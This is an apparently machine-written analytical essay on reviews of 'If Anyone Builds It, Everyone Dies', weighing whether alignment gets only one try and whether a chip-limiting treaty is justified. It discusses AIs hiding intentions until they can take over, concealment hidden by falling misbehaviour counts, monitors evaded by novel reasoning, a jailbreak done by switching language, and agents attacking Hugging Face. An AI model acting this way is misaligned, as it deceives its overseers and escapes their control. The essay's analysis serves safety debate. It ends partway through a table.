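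Scher and colleagues also propose to reach their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build confidence between countries, and adding restrictions as political will grows. MacAskill could support the first stages as they stand. During those stages the two campaigns would hardly compete, and his objection that the ban is a distraction would be much weaker. He would disagree with MIRI about the later stages, when governments would have to decide whether to stop AI development for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk compared with the present race, but they want leaders to prepare for a much longer one in case five years is not enough.

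## Clara Collier and Boaz Barak on whether there is only one try

Clara Collier and Boaz Barak reject step 2 because they doubt that there is a single final attempt at alignment. They expect AI to improve gradually enough for people to learn as they go. Shlegeris and MacAskill, by contrast, hope that the years before superintelligence will make the final attempt easier. Neither Collier nor Barak thinks AI is safe. Collier counts herself among the people who seriously worry about superintelligence, and Barak works on safety at OpenAI.

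### The forecast behind the chip limit

Other reviewers accept the book's warning but argue over its remedy. Collier, writing in Asterisk, thinks the warning and the remedy are hard to separate, because the limit of eight chips follows from specific beliefs about how AI will develop. One is that the danger will come from a single superintelligent AI that no other system can monitor or counter. Another is that this AI will improve its own code so much that the number of chips it runs on hardly matters.

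The belief that better code can reduce the need for chips would explain why the limit is so low. But if an AI needed almost no chips, it could run on hardware that no inspector would count, and the ban would fail. The ban makes sense only if chips matter a lot now and will matter less as methods improve.

Collier similarly argues that the claim of a single try holds only if superintelligence will be so different from today's AIs that studying them teaches us nothing. That could happen in a fast takeoff, in which AI jumps rapidly from below human level to far above it on most intellectual tasks. In its older writings, MIRI expected this to come from an intelligence explosion, informally called "FOOM". Collier finds two sentences about this in the book's introduction and no defence of it. If progress is continuous, even fairly fast, she writes, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot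 at the goal".

Her evidence for continuity is that AI progress has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but they have spent a good while there. This counts against his record of predicting how fast AI will progress. It is weaker evidence about the part of that progress that matters for step 2, because a smooth curve of average performance does not show at what point an AI becomes able to overpower people, or how it will behave then.

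Collier also criticizes how the book uses evidence. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that engineers would write AIs by hand, and he concluded that the AIs' values would go wrong. Companies now train AIs instead, largely on human writing, yet he has reached the same conclusion. The book cites Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. It does not mention that developers have since made such open hostility vanishingly rare, even though ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when she wrote. She agrees that the same fixes may not work on much more capable systems, but she objects that the book counts today's AIs as evidence only when they misbehave.

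In response to an earlier version of Collier's essay, Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. She disagrees. She finds it very hard to believe that extinction is certain, or that every attempt to prevent it must fail, unless there is a radical jump.

### One spacecraft and one asteroid

Max Harms, whom 80,000 Hours introduces as an alignment researcher at MIRI since 2017, answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He says he learned from the book that the argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. In the book's story, Sable cannot improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after humanity has lost control, and Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way on purpose. The argument does not depend on there being a single AI either. The book says that thousands of superhuman AIs would lead to the same outcome, and the online supplement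 says it is hard to predict whether one AI would come to dominate. Harms says he has never heard Yudkowsky claim that computing power will be irrelevant.

In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz says Collier seems to be "arguing with a phantom". He adds that several equally powerful AIs would make matters worse, because competition leaves developers less room to invest in safety.

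Harms and Mowshowitz are largely right about what the book says, and this weakens Collier's account of where the chip limit comes from. The case for the limit depends on the claim that nobody can tell beforehand which advance will be fatal, not on a lone, self-improving AI. Someone who expects AI to progress continuously can still dispute that claim.

Harms also disputes how much the limit would hurt the economy. Collier reports that mainstream safety organisations think it would "tank the global economy", and Harms asks how. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he points out that few people own that many chips and that existing AI tools could stay in use. He accepts that Nvidia's share price would fall and that the world would lose whatever the next AIs might have produced, but he doesn't think missing out on a gain makes the world poorer. That distinction is fair, but a crash in technology shares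 could hurt people who never owned a chip, and he doesn't examine how far the damage might spread.

His main answer is that having only one try doesn't depend on whether earlier work is useful. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth so late that there was time for only one mission to deflect it, engineers would already have spacecraft and much relevant knowledge. They would still get only one try, because a miss would kill everyone.

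Harms grants that a long period of studying weaker AIs would help, and wants AI development to go slowly for that reason. He compares the hope of preparing this way to a role-playing game, in which players fight weak enemies until they are ready for a strong one. But he argues that failing with weak AIs is failing at "related goals that are likely easier". Beating an AI that tries to take over the world may teach its makers something, but it doesn't give them experience of an AI strong enough to win.

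This is the best reply to Collier's sentence about having more than one shot, and it succeeds because nobody can repeat a test that has killed everyone, however smoothly AI improves. But the reply is partly true by definition, since Harms says the "It" in the book's title is a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, and nobody could expect a second chance after building that. The definition doesn't settle how likely people are to build one after years of practice.

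Practice can raise the chance of success more than retries do. Three independent attempts, each with a 50 per cent chance, would succeed at least once 87.5 per cent of the time. A team that gets only one attempt, but has learned enough from easier problems to have a 90 per cent chance, does slightly better. Similarly, in the asteroid example, engineers who understand orbits and have flown many missions might well hit the target. That example supports step 2 but not step 3, which says that work on weaker systems will not make the field ready.

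Collier also attacks the alchemy comparison, which was supposed to support step 3. She says real alchemical texts were painfully specific about procedure, and that Isaac Newton wrote about alchemy much as he wrote about physics. Harms thinks the book's target is detailed recipes combined with ignorance of general principles. If so, the comparison still fits AI training fairly well, but it is little help in predicting how soon researchers might find the principles.

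### What Collier gave up and what she kept

Replying under Harms's post, Collier admitted that she had described the jump in the most extreme way, and that her description was not accurate. An earlier version of her review had called the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". She now claimed only that the book's argument needs a fairly radical break between the first dangerous AI and the ones before it. She had meant that gradual progress might make AI safe, not that it would, and that the book does not answer the strong case for this possibility. She would have agreed with a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high.

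Collier also made a better argument than the one she withdrew. She pointed out that a superintelligent AI would not necessarily be able to take over the world. Whether it could would depend on how people and other AIs responded, and on problems that intelligence alone might not solve. The biologists she had asked were extremely sceptical that an AI could engineer a disease like Sable's without many rounds of slow laboratory experiments. So there might be a wide range of ability in which AIs outdo human experts but still cannot defeat humanity.

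Continuity threatens step 3 only if the range is wide and misaligned AIs within it act on their aims. People would then see failed takeovers by systems very similar to the one that could succeed.

Much of the thread under Harms's post is about whether Sable represents a jump in capability. Alexander had complained about the technique that makes Sable smarter, and Collier objected to the line "A new sort of mind begins to think." A commenter corrected several of her details. Sable reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words because its engineers built it that way, and its abilities come from three technical advances, not one. The book also says that AIs had been thinking about avoiding retraining since 2024. Another commenter thought her point survived, because during its overnight run Sable develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and defeats the tools that monitor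 it.

The commenter who had corrected her replied that safeguards already fail in this way. In late 2022 companies trained chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024 users were still getting around the training by asking in Portuguese, because it had not removed the underlying knowledge. A monitor that recognises a thought in one form may likewise miss it in another.

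Collier answered that other safeguards have worked, so such cases call for great care but don't show that failure is inevitable. She also distrusted the book's contrast between an AI's "deep" capabilities and a company's "shallow" tricks, because calling a safeguard shallow already implies that it will fail. She asked what a deep solution would be and how people could recognise one. Yudkowsky and Soares need an answer as much as their critics do, because their ban is supposed to end some day, and whoever ends it will have to judge that the solution is deep enough before running a test that cannot be repeated.

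In a reply that appears to be his, Harms concedes that the book does not show that building superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. He also calls it "dumb" to defend the book by saying that it is only about present techniques, because what matters is how good alignment methods will be when somebody builds superintelligence. Greenblatt made a similar point to Raemon. Harms still thinks the danger is great enough to justify slowing AI down and doing much more alignment research.

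Collier thinks it matters for policy whether extinction is inevitable or only possible, since without certainty people have to weigh one risk against another. That is true, but people who weigh the risks can still favour a halt. She herself considers the chance of extinction unacceptably high, and she does not say what governments should do about it if the book's proposal is wrong.

### Barak's many shots

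Boaz Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) records his quick impressions, as he had no time for a full review. He praises Yudkowsky and Soares for stating their fears and their policy openly instead of pushing for regulation under some other pretext. His main disagreement is that they see things as binary and he sees them as continuous. They divide AI into harmless systems and superintelligence, and they treat an AI that might help with alignment research as either too weak to be of much use or too dangerous to trust.

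Barak expects AI to overtake humans at different skills at different times, not all at a single moment. He also expects that as AI improves, so will the defences and research of the people who use it. He thinks this points to policies very different from an almost total ban on AI development, though he does not say which.

He also thinks people can control systems they don't fully understand. Microsoft Windows has tens of millions of lines of code, and Microsoft still discovers security holes in it, yet people use it and Microsoft can change it. The example suits his view of ordinary AI products but is less useful against step 2, because Microsoft often learns of a hole after release and then repairs it. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can do that with the last and most dangerous AI.

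Yudkowsky replied under the post that he worries about the gap between failures people can learn from and the point where "failure kills the observer". Methods still have to work on the far side of that gap, he wrote, even if the crossing is smooth. He complained that whenever he says this, some readers think he is talking about sudden takeoffs or a single dominant AI.

Barak replied that there are many points between a failure that leaks someone's private data and one that kills everyone. In computer security, an AI might first match a top expert of 2025, then a top hacking team, then the most capable states. At each stage, researchers could see which alignment methods still worked. He does not believe a method could work one day and fail completely after a single 16-hour run on 200,000 chips, as happens with Sable. As he reads the story, that run adds very little to Sable's earlier training.

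The online supplement gives an example of how tests might still mislead. Suppose you want to know whether Bob, a co-worker, would make a safe dictator of your country, so you make him mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so you have learned little about what he would do with an army.

Barak thinks the example leaves out most of what will happen. He expects AI companies to release many generations of Bobs, each with more responsibility than the last. The first will work as interns, and later ones will manage teams and perhaps govern a town and then a province. For the book to be right, every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which he finds highly unlikely. If people fail, he expects they will have "had many shots and missed them all".

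A reader of the post summed up the other side differently, saying that "you can only lose once in a repeated game". Each new AI able to take over is a new test, and passing earlier tests does not make up for failing a later one, so having more tries is reassuring only if people learn quickly between them. If each of ten such AIs had a 5 per cent chance of being fatally misaligned, humanity would survive all ten about 60 per cent of the time. If better methods halved the risk with each generation, starting from 5 per cent, the figure would be about 90 per cent, however many generations followed.

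Other readers argued about how much the change from harmless to dangerous matters. One noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, because the differences between the two places don't affect how it works, and said Yudkowsky's argument is too abstract to show that AI is any different. Another replied that an AI that can take over has a reason to betray people, while a weaker AI mostly does not. The reply is the stronger point, because nothing about an ordinary machine would make it work well only until it reached Australia.

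Another reader raised a separate problem. A weak AI could be helpful enough even if its goals differed slightly from humanity's. A later AI, able to take over, might get rid of humanity even if its goals were at least as close to humanity's, because it could pursue the same small error much further. If so, alignment would have to improve as AI became more powerful.

Barak sees one way to get a real jump. AIs would have to train their successors without human help, and each successor would have to be smarter than the model before it but take only *c* times as many computing operations to train, with *c* below 1. If the first model takes eight months to train and *c* is a half, the next takes four months, then two, and the whole endless series takes 16 months, which is fast but not overnight. In 2025 he saw no sign that AI was heading this way, since more intelligence still required more computing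 power, and more computing power required new hardware. He said new evidence could change his mind.

### Whether a dangerous AI would show itself

Barak's optimism depends on people detecting misaligned AIs early. He accepts that AIs might become less safe with each generation, and that current alignment methods will not be good enough for much stronger systems. But he expects a tendency to act covertly to grow gradually, so that people would notice it in laboratories or, failing that, through real-world harm, long before an AI could kill everyone.

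A commenter whom Barak addresses as Ryan, presumably Greenblatt, agreed that researchers could probably study AIs that hide their intentions, but thought this could easily go wrong. In the commenter's example, AIs above some level of ability *X* can reliably wait undetected, but they can take over only at a much higher level *Y*, and they are content to let a later AI take over. Researchers could then study only the AIs below *X*, but their methods would have to work all the way up to *Y*. The AIs just below *X* would be the most informative but also hard to catch. The commenter called this example relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. Barak agreed that this kind of scheming is among the harder things to study, but still thought that work on current and upcoming models could give useful insights.

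Another commenter imagined an AI whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day. If it has decided to act at 23 per cent, it makes no attempt for 22 days and then acts with full commitment, so its behaviour changes suddenly even though its ability has grown steadily. A very careful company might persuade the AI that its chances were five points better than they were. The AI would then act on day 18, with a real chance of 18 per cent. The company would probably contain it and could study what it had done, but an 18 per cent chance of losing everything is a terrible risk to take for one experiment.

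Barak answered that there will be many copies of many models, and that some will be caught even if all of them calculate correctly. This argument is strongest for models from different companies. If 10,000 copies each had a one-in-10,000 chance of acting too early, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would do so about 63 per cent of the time. But copies of one model think alike, and they may all wait for the same reason. Barak could still reply that real AIs are not perfect at anything, so they would not be perfect at waiting either.

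One of his co-authors on a paper about scheming AIs was less hopeful. The co-author expects observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests and companies train them harder for safety, and this will look like progress. Companies will also have commercial reasons to train away the misbehaviour they can see without fixing its causes. Kokotajlo similarly argued that no test catches every kind of misalignment, so each generation may look better aligned while the kinds nobody can test for get worse.

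This affects Barak's central argument, which treats a falling number of failures as a good sign and a rising number as a warning. If concealment also makes the number fall, people can't tell from the number alone which situation they are in. They would also need other evidence, such as a way to inspect what the AI is thinking.

Like Barak, Kokotajlo expects progress to be fairly continuous, but he thinks it will be too fast to produce the incidents that would teach people most. In such an incident, an AI would scheme against its own company, take over the company's data centre or win its leaders' trust, and cause more trouble before being caught. Kokotajlo said that if this happened repeatedly before any AI could succeed, he would move closer to Barak's view and agree that people had several chances to learn to control AIs of that strength.

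### The ladder and the moment to stop

The book compares AI companies to people climbing a ladder. Each rung below the top multiplies a company's money by five, but the first climber to reach the top sets off an explosion that kills everyone. Nobody can see how many rungs are left. Barak writes that experience with AI so far does not suggest the world works this way.

A reader asked Barak what experience he meant and whether he thought AIs had been getting safer. The reader also thought Barak had misdescribed the ladder image, and that the explosion came at some unknown rung, not at the top. Barak quoted the page to show that the explosion came at the top rung. The reader accepted the correction, and Barak changed his post to make clear that the climbers cannot see where the ladder ends. That detail matters more than the position of the rung, since climbers who could see the top would stop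 one rung below it.

Barak said he was not claiming that AIs were getting safer. They might well be getting riskier, he said, but people would then see safety failures become more frequent long before one could kill everyone. The book's ladder analogy includes no such warning, because only the money changes from one rung to the next.

A warning of this kind is useful only if governments have time to act on it. Barak told another commenter that he would expect the harm to grow exponentially. If it began with an accident that killed 100 people and became ten times as large at each step, it would reach everyone on Earth in about eight steps. The growth would be continuous whether a step took a year or a month, but governments would have about eight years to respond in the first case and only eight months in the second, which is less time than most treaties need.

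The reader then asked Barak for a prediction, not a promise, of the least worrying thing that would lead to a pause in development. The reader did not know what believers in gradual progress would find worrying, and took little comfort from voluntary policies that companies can change when they become inconvenient. Barak does not appear to have answered.

His alternative to the ban is therefore incomplete. If frequent failures are to replace an immediate halt, somebody has to decide beforehand how many failures, or how bad, are enough to stop. Otherwise each failure will be a little worse than the last one people tolerated, and none will look like the moment to stop. OpenAI says in its safety framework that it will halt development of a model that can fully automate AI research until it has specified safeguards. Barak's co-author on the scheming paper pointed out that a model just below that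 level would also be very dangerous, and doubted that a company could safely release it and look for failures.

Barak had asked the other side a similar question: what evidence from current AIs would change Yudkowsky's expectations? A commenter offered two possibilities. Models could almost never fail safety tests, delete users' code or lie in their reasoning, or researchers could fully understand GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by today's standards. Either would make the commenter think the world much saner, but probably wouldn't change their overall view. Another commenter warned against the first, because driving a measured rate towards zero can feel like progress when it is not.

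Barak complains that no evidence about alignment seems able to change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds, because it all comes from systems too weak to be dangerous. The complaint is partly fair, since a person who rejects every possible test in advance cannot find out that he is wrong. But Yudkowsky and Soares can make the same complaint about Barak, because a safety researcher who expects visible warnings but does not say which of them should stop development is also hard to refute.

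### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 provided a test of sorts. AI companies disclosed that year that their agents, AIs that carry out long tasks on their own, had taken actions nobody had authorised. The best known was the attack on Hugging Face. Pauses followed at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Misaligned behaviour did show up in the real world while the damage was still limited, as Barak had said it would. The pauses also partly answer the question he had left open, because they show that an incident far short of mass death can make a leading company stop some of its work. Anyone who took the ladder to mean that there would be no warning should now be less confident in it.

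But Yudkowsky and Soares did not say that. They answered "maybe" when asked about warning shots, and Harms wrote in 2025 that developers were already noticing a steady trickle of red flags. He doubted only that the flags would be blatant enough to make people change course. Both sides therefore expected something like the events of 2026, so those events should not change a reader's view much. Suppose such incidents had a 90 per cent chance on Barak's view and a 60 per cent chance on Yudkowsky and Soares's. A reader who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Barak's a 60 per cent chance of being right and theirs 40 per cent.

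The pauses are stronger evidence against Harms's expectation that warnings would not be blatant enough, though how much stronger depends on what the companies do afterwards. A commenter under Barak's post had complained that developers patch each failure without fixing the underlying problem, and a pause that ended with another patch would support that complaint.

None of this shows that the last test can be repeated. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, developers can study the agents, change the training and try again, but only because everyone is still alive. The incidents also involve only agents that people caught, so they provide little evidence about an agent that is able to wait. Breaking into another company's systems is also much less serious than the case that would have shifted Kokotajlo's view, in which an AI gains control of its own developer and is then caught.

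The case for the ban depends on whether fixes made after such incidents will still work on AIs strong enough to win. If the incidents stopped after a pause, a company could not tell from that alone whether its agents had become better aligned or better at avoiding notice.

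## Journalists and policy writers on the warning and the remedy

Collier and Barak wrote for readers who already followed the debate about alignment. Reviewers for newspapers, magazines and policy journals had to introduce the authors, the argument and the treaty in a single article, and many gave the treaty little space. Some argued about the ban, some mentioned it in passing and some left it out. Reviewers who left it out took no position on it, however alarmed or scornful their tone.

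### A record of failed predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares write that people have often played down catastrophic risks, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. In The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (September 2025), David Shariatmadari answers that predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong too, from Malthus's warning about overpopulation to the Y2K computer bug. Yudkowsky himself once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari does not think this record refutes their warning, because someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial prophet of doom and still be right. He adds that readers should watch for motivated reasoning of their own.

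A failed prediction is evidence about the person who made it, so it matters most to readers who rely on that person's judgement. If a reader puts the danger at 20 per cent, and thinks an expert is four times as likely to give a warning if the danger is real as if it isn't, hearing the warning should raise the estimate to 50 per cent. If the expert turns out to predict doom either way, the warning is not evidence of danger and the estimate goes back to 20 per cent. It doesn't fall lower, because a false alarm about nanotechnology is not evidence that AI is safe. Readers who have followed the argument about how companies train AIs can judge it without trusting Yudkowsky. Y2K is a doubtful example of a false alarm, since programmers spent years repairing the fault beforehand.

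Yudkowsky's forecasting record weakens the case for the ban more than it weakens the warning. An overconfident forecaster can be right that a danger exists but wrong that it is nearly certain, and the treaty depends on leaders who also believe it is nearly certain. Shariatmadari discusses whether to believe the forecast but gives no reason to support or oppose a treaty.

### Understanding the ban without accepting it

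In *Book Review*, published by the online AI publication Transformer, the reviewer finds the main case for the danger fairly intuitive but doesn't think the book explains why an AI with strange goals would exterminate humanity. The reviewer points out that humans keep monkeys around, although getting rid of them might serve human aims better. A commenter replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species as a side effect. That is a good answer to anyone who relies on human restraint, though the surviving monkeys show that one species can dominate another without wiping it out.

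Transformer's reviewer calls the ban's measures draconian but "completely understandable" given what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. If there may be no warning shot, the next training run could be fatal, and shutting everything down now may be sensible. But the reviewer says the book spends far too little time explaining why governments should take these particular measures, or why other proposals would be inadequate. The reviewer therefore stops at step 4 of the argument and wants a better case for step 5. Alexander reached a similar conditional verdict, but he also thought governments could run such a regime once they had agreed to it.

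The commenter pointed out that nobody can cover everything in 233 pages and that the online supplement goes into more detail. The supplement discusses some alternatives, including a joint international project, so the authors have answered part of the complaint, but people who read only the book won't see those answers.

The reviewer ends by agreeing that, until people know how to make advanced AI safe, "we must, at some point, stop climbing" the ladder in the book's analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop now, but the reviewer doesn't say when to stop or who should decide, so this isn't clear support for their ban. MacAskill could also agree that we must stop at some point, since he wants governments to be able to slow AI down later.

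### Stopping the companies

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, writes that she agrees with about half of what he and Soares say. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, she calls it outrageous that anyone is even trying to build a superintelligence.

One reviewer finds it easy to believe that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. She compares human plans for imprisoning one to young children lying to one parent about what the other said, not realising that parents can text each other. Even a perfect plan would need people to follow it, and she notes that the United States cannot stop the sale of its own valuable chips to China, its main rival.

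She is less sure about the rest. Besides the claims that the book argues at length, she thinks it relies on two premises that it barely defends:

- Nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the power to form and pursue long-term goals.
- It makes no sense to wait for more warning signs, so any measure worth taking is worth taking now.

The premise about goals affects how much people would lose under a ban. If companies could build a far better ChatGPT with no aims beyond answering the question, a ban would deprive people of new medicines and cheap energy without making them safer. Governments could instead forbid only systems with long-term goals, much as MacAskill suggested banning certain kinds of AI. Piper can't rule out such a ChatGPT, but she points out that companies also want AI employees that act independently, and that even a question typed into a browser can make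 an AI plan and carry out research.

She explains Yudkowsky's attitude to waiting for more signs by comparing AI to a plane with an even chance of crashing, which you would ground before running tests. The comparison is incomplete because engineers can look for a fault in a plane on the ground, but Shlegeris and MacAskill expect researchers to learn most from AIs that nobody has built yet.

Piper thinks companies have no right to risk other people's lives by building superintelligence. If she were running for president, she would tell them they may not build it, and would work with the rest of the world to make sure nobody else did. But she isn't optimistic that the world will give up so much promised wealth without proof that superintelligence is possible, near and impossible to control. Waiting for that proof would be too dangerous if a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight,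 but she considers the claim that this could happen the weakest part of the book's argument.

She therefore supports a prohibition on superintelligence but doesn't accept the case for halting everything at once. Her prohibition would be hard to draft. She complains that AI executives have recently stopped talking about superintelligence without changing their research much, and unless a law defined which training runs count, companies could call the same work product development. Mowshowitz's narrower prohibition has the same problem. She also expects the world to demand proof that nobody can control a superintelligence, which is a difficulty because the clearest evidence would be that somebody had lost control of one.

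### Kraus's three unsettled questions

Jakub Kraus, a journalist who used to work at the Center for AI Policy, reviewed the book for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) calls the book's case vivid and intriguing but not a knockdown argument. He thinks the risk of extinction depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled and perhaps cannot settle. The table relates these questions to the five steps.

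| Kraus's question | Steps affected | What a hopeful answer would mean |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is alignment? | 1 and 3 | Present or improved methods might produce a safe superintelligence |
| Would a misaligned AI succeed in overthrowing humanity? | 1, 2 and 4 | People might stop it, survive and try again |
| What will happen before the first superhuman AI? | 3, 4 and 5 | Research and public alarm might make both lesser measures and a treaty work better |

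Besides space probes, the book compares alignment with nuclear reactors, where a reaction can run out of control faster than people can respond, and with computer security, where defences must hold against an intelligent attacker, which could be the superintelligence itself. Kraus warns that such comparisons can mislead, especially about a technology with no clear precedent. The online supplement argues that superintelligence is a harder problem than nuclear weapons, which cannot copy or improve themselves. He replies that this is another analogy and that the opposite one is just as easy to make, since nuclear weapons evolved from lethal explosives and AI from mostly harmless chat assistants. His warning is sound, but his example is less convincing after 2026, when agents from the same line of development as those assistants attacked Hugging Face.

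Kraus raises a similar doubt about the book's comparison between AI training and evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares say that evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, yet produced people who crave ice cream. They argue that training could likewise give an AI aims nobody intended. Kraus answers that no engineer oversaw evolution or paused it to run tests and make changes. This is a real difference, but dog breeders do oversee selection and have still produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

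Kraus thinks perhaps the best reason for optimism is that AIs could speed up alignment research. The supplement claims that humans can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right, a claim he finds rather bold. He admits that today's chatbots make things up and have occasionally encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts. Still, he finds it hard to rule out that AIs in the near future will have useful insights and be aligned well enough not to murder anyone. That possibility is enough to cast doubt on near-certain extinction, but a government would want stronger evidence before relying on AIs to help solve alignment.

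Kraus also doubts that a misaligned AI would necessarily win, because intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's story, Sable gets past every obstacle, but Kraus thinks people could have made each one harder to overcome. Researchers could have been more cautious when Sable began to think in a language they couldn't read. The company could have guarded the model's weights, and biology laboratories could have tightened their security. Cheap, fast language models could have checked Sable's memories and emails for signs of malice.

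Even without these defences, a moderately superhuman AI might struggle to invent new weapons, and other AIs and billions of people might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the other AIs to collude with it, since nobody knows how to keep any of them on humanity's side. Kraus replies that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion.

His defences would work best if nearly everyone adopted them, because an AI can look for the weakest target. Suppose 50 laboratories could each make a pathogen for it, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of being fooled. The AI would have about a 92 per cent chance of fooling at least one. If better security cut each laboratory's chance of being fooled to 1 per cent, the AI's chance would fall to about 40 per cent. Such a large gain from an incremental measure counts against step 4, but a great deal of danger would remain.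 Piper's doubt that people would follow even a perfect plan also applies to these defences.

Kraus then asks what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. In the book's scenario, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics, when it finishes training. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it uncritically, and no meaningful regulations exist. Intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its cyberattacks, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus finds all this unrealistic for 2025 and even less plausible in a world with AI as capable as Sable. He thinks job losses, deepfake scams or a bioterrorist attack might alarm people well before then. The supplement replies that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says that assessing this claim would need a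 book of its own.

Shlegeris also complained that the book neglects how the world will change, but he was thinking mainly of what researchers would learn. Kraus adds the public's reaction. Alarm makes transparency rules easier to pass and a treaty easier to sign, so it doesn't favour lesser measures over the ban. A reader who expects shocks therefore has reason to be more hopeful about step 5.

### What follows if the questions stay open

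Kraus says little about the treaty and does not say whether governments should sign it. He calls the book's proposed response drastic and suggests that milder measures could also be valuable, particularly if superintelligence proves relatively easy to align and control. Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI, and Kraus considers such confidence premature. He also thinks it is far too early for sceptics to claim they were right, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

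A reader who doesn't know the answer to any of the three questions might give each bad answer an even chance. If the answers are independent, the chance that all three are bad, leading to catastrophe, is one in eight. No regulator would license a power station with that risk. But one in eight is far below the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on to make rival powers sign and obey. The danger could be great enough to justify severe measures but too uncertain for governments to agree on the most severe one.

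Governments also can't just wait for the answers. They will see what happens before superintelligence as it happens, and research on weaker systems can show part of how hard alignment is. But no one can directly test whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity without letting one try.

The policy that best fits this uncertainty puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build a more dangerous system, similar to the standard Shlegeris supports. Meanwhile, governments could make biology laboratories safer, start tracking chips and require companies to protect their model weights. These steps would be useful even if some of the answers turned out to be bad.

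To support the book's ban, a reader must also believe that nobody can safely set a threshold below which companies may keep working on AI. Kraus, like Collier and Barak, doubts that there will be a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study and the first AIs strong enough to kill everyone. If he is right, lessons from weaker systems are more likely to apply to stronger ones, but officials will also find it harder to decide where to set the threshold.

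### War and shareholder value

In *The end is nigh* (2025), his review for the British magazine The Spectator, James Ball rejects the ban without settling any of these questions. He argues that enforcing it would have "a huge chance" of starting a global thermonuclear war, which would itself exterminate humanity. He mocks the idea that the superpowers would trust one another to keep their commitments, or that China would not object if the United States attacked North Korea over AI research. He also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares often admit to stepping outside their expertise and then make confident recommendations.

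Ball leaves out the steps before an attack. The draft treaty normally starts with milder measures, and Soares told The Spectator's American edition that force should be a last resort if diplomacy fails. If China had signed the treaty, it would also have accepted such enforcement in advance. But it might still object when an attack on its neighbour began, and Ball is right that the plan requires a great deal of trust between rivals.

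Whether the ban is worth the risk of war depends on how likely AI is to cause extinction. Suppose nuclear war is half as bad as extinction. A ban that cut the risk of extinction from 95 to 10 per cent would be worth having even if it made nuclear war certain. A ban that cut the risk from 10 to 2 per cent would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of nuclear war by more than 16 percentage points. Ball gives no figures. He accepts that this could be the doomsday prediction that comes true, but says the book skips over why safeguards would inevitably fail.

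Danyl McLauchlan's *Book of the Day* (2025), a review in the New Zealand Listener, calls a moratorium unlikely but doesn't judge whether a ban would be right. McLauchlan's reasons are that the biggest technology companies have bet heavily on AI and that Nvidia, whose chips Yudkowsky wants to restrict, is the most valuable company in the world. He says nobody will write off that much shareholder value, even though the future of the species might be at stake. His prediction doesn't rule out support for a ban, and he takes the danger seriously enough to end by asking how many chances his readers want to take with that future.

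By September 2026 his prediction looked a little less likely to come true. Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, reports that the British MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain and require the country to champion an international ban. In the United States, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar had announced legislation with similar aims. Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, and Miotti has an interest in stressing the momentum because his non-profit, ControlAI, campaigns for such laws and has given its own draft to congressional offices.

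ControlAI's draft would let other AI development continue, so it is closer to Piper's prohibition than to the book's general halt, and it would threaten less of Nvidia's business. Miotti nevertheless claims that merely slowing down would not reduce the danger of extinction. Even Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, don't claim this.

### Three verdicts

Coverage of the book tends to combine three verdicts: that it is worth reading, that the danger is real, and that the ban is right. The publisher's description advertises a New York Times bestseller that The New Yorker and The Guardian both named among the best books of 2025. It also quotes Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, saying it may prove to be the most important book of our time. None of this praise concerns a treaty, though a shopper could easily take it as support for the authors' policy.

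A hostile review, like a place on a list of best books, can be mistaken for a verdict on the proposed treaty. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a review for the New Statesman, Watkins (2025) is contemptuous of Yudkowsky, saying that he is not a serious person and has not written a serious book. But Watkins admits that he can't tell whether AI will one day kill everyone, and he never argues about the ban. He mentions only that the book has dropped any talk of nuclear strikes on data centres, which he sees as part of an effort to make Yudkowsky respectable. Ball, by contrast, finished the book fearing a nuclear war.

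The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, an excerpt from a Washington Post review, seems to criticize the remedy but may not engage with it. It calls the book's instructions vague and says there is no undoing AI. But the limit of eight chips is specific, and the ban would leave existing AI tools in use.

The table separates the verdicts of six reviewers.

| Review | The book | The danger | The ban |
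|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Much-needed warning, painful to read | Real | Understandable on the authors' beliefs, but they have not made the case |
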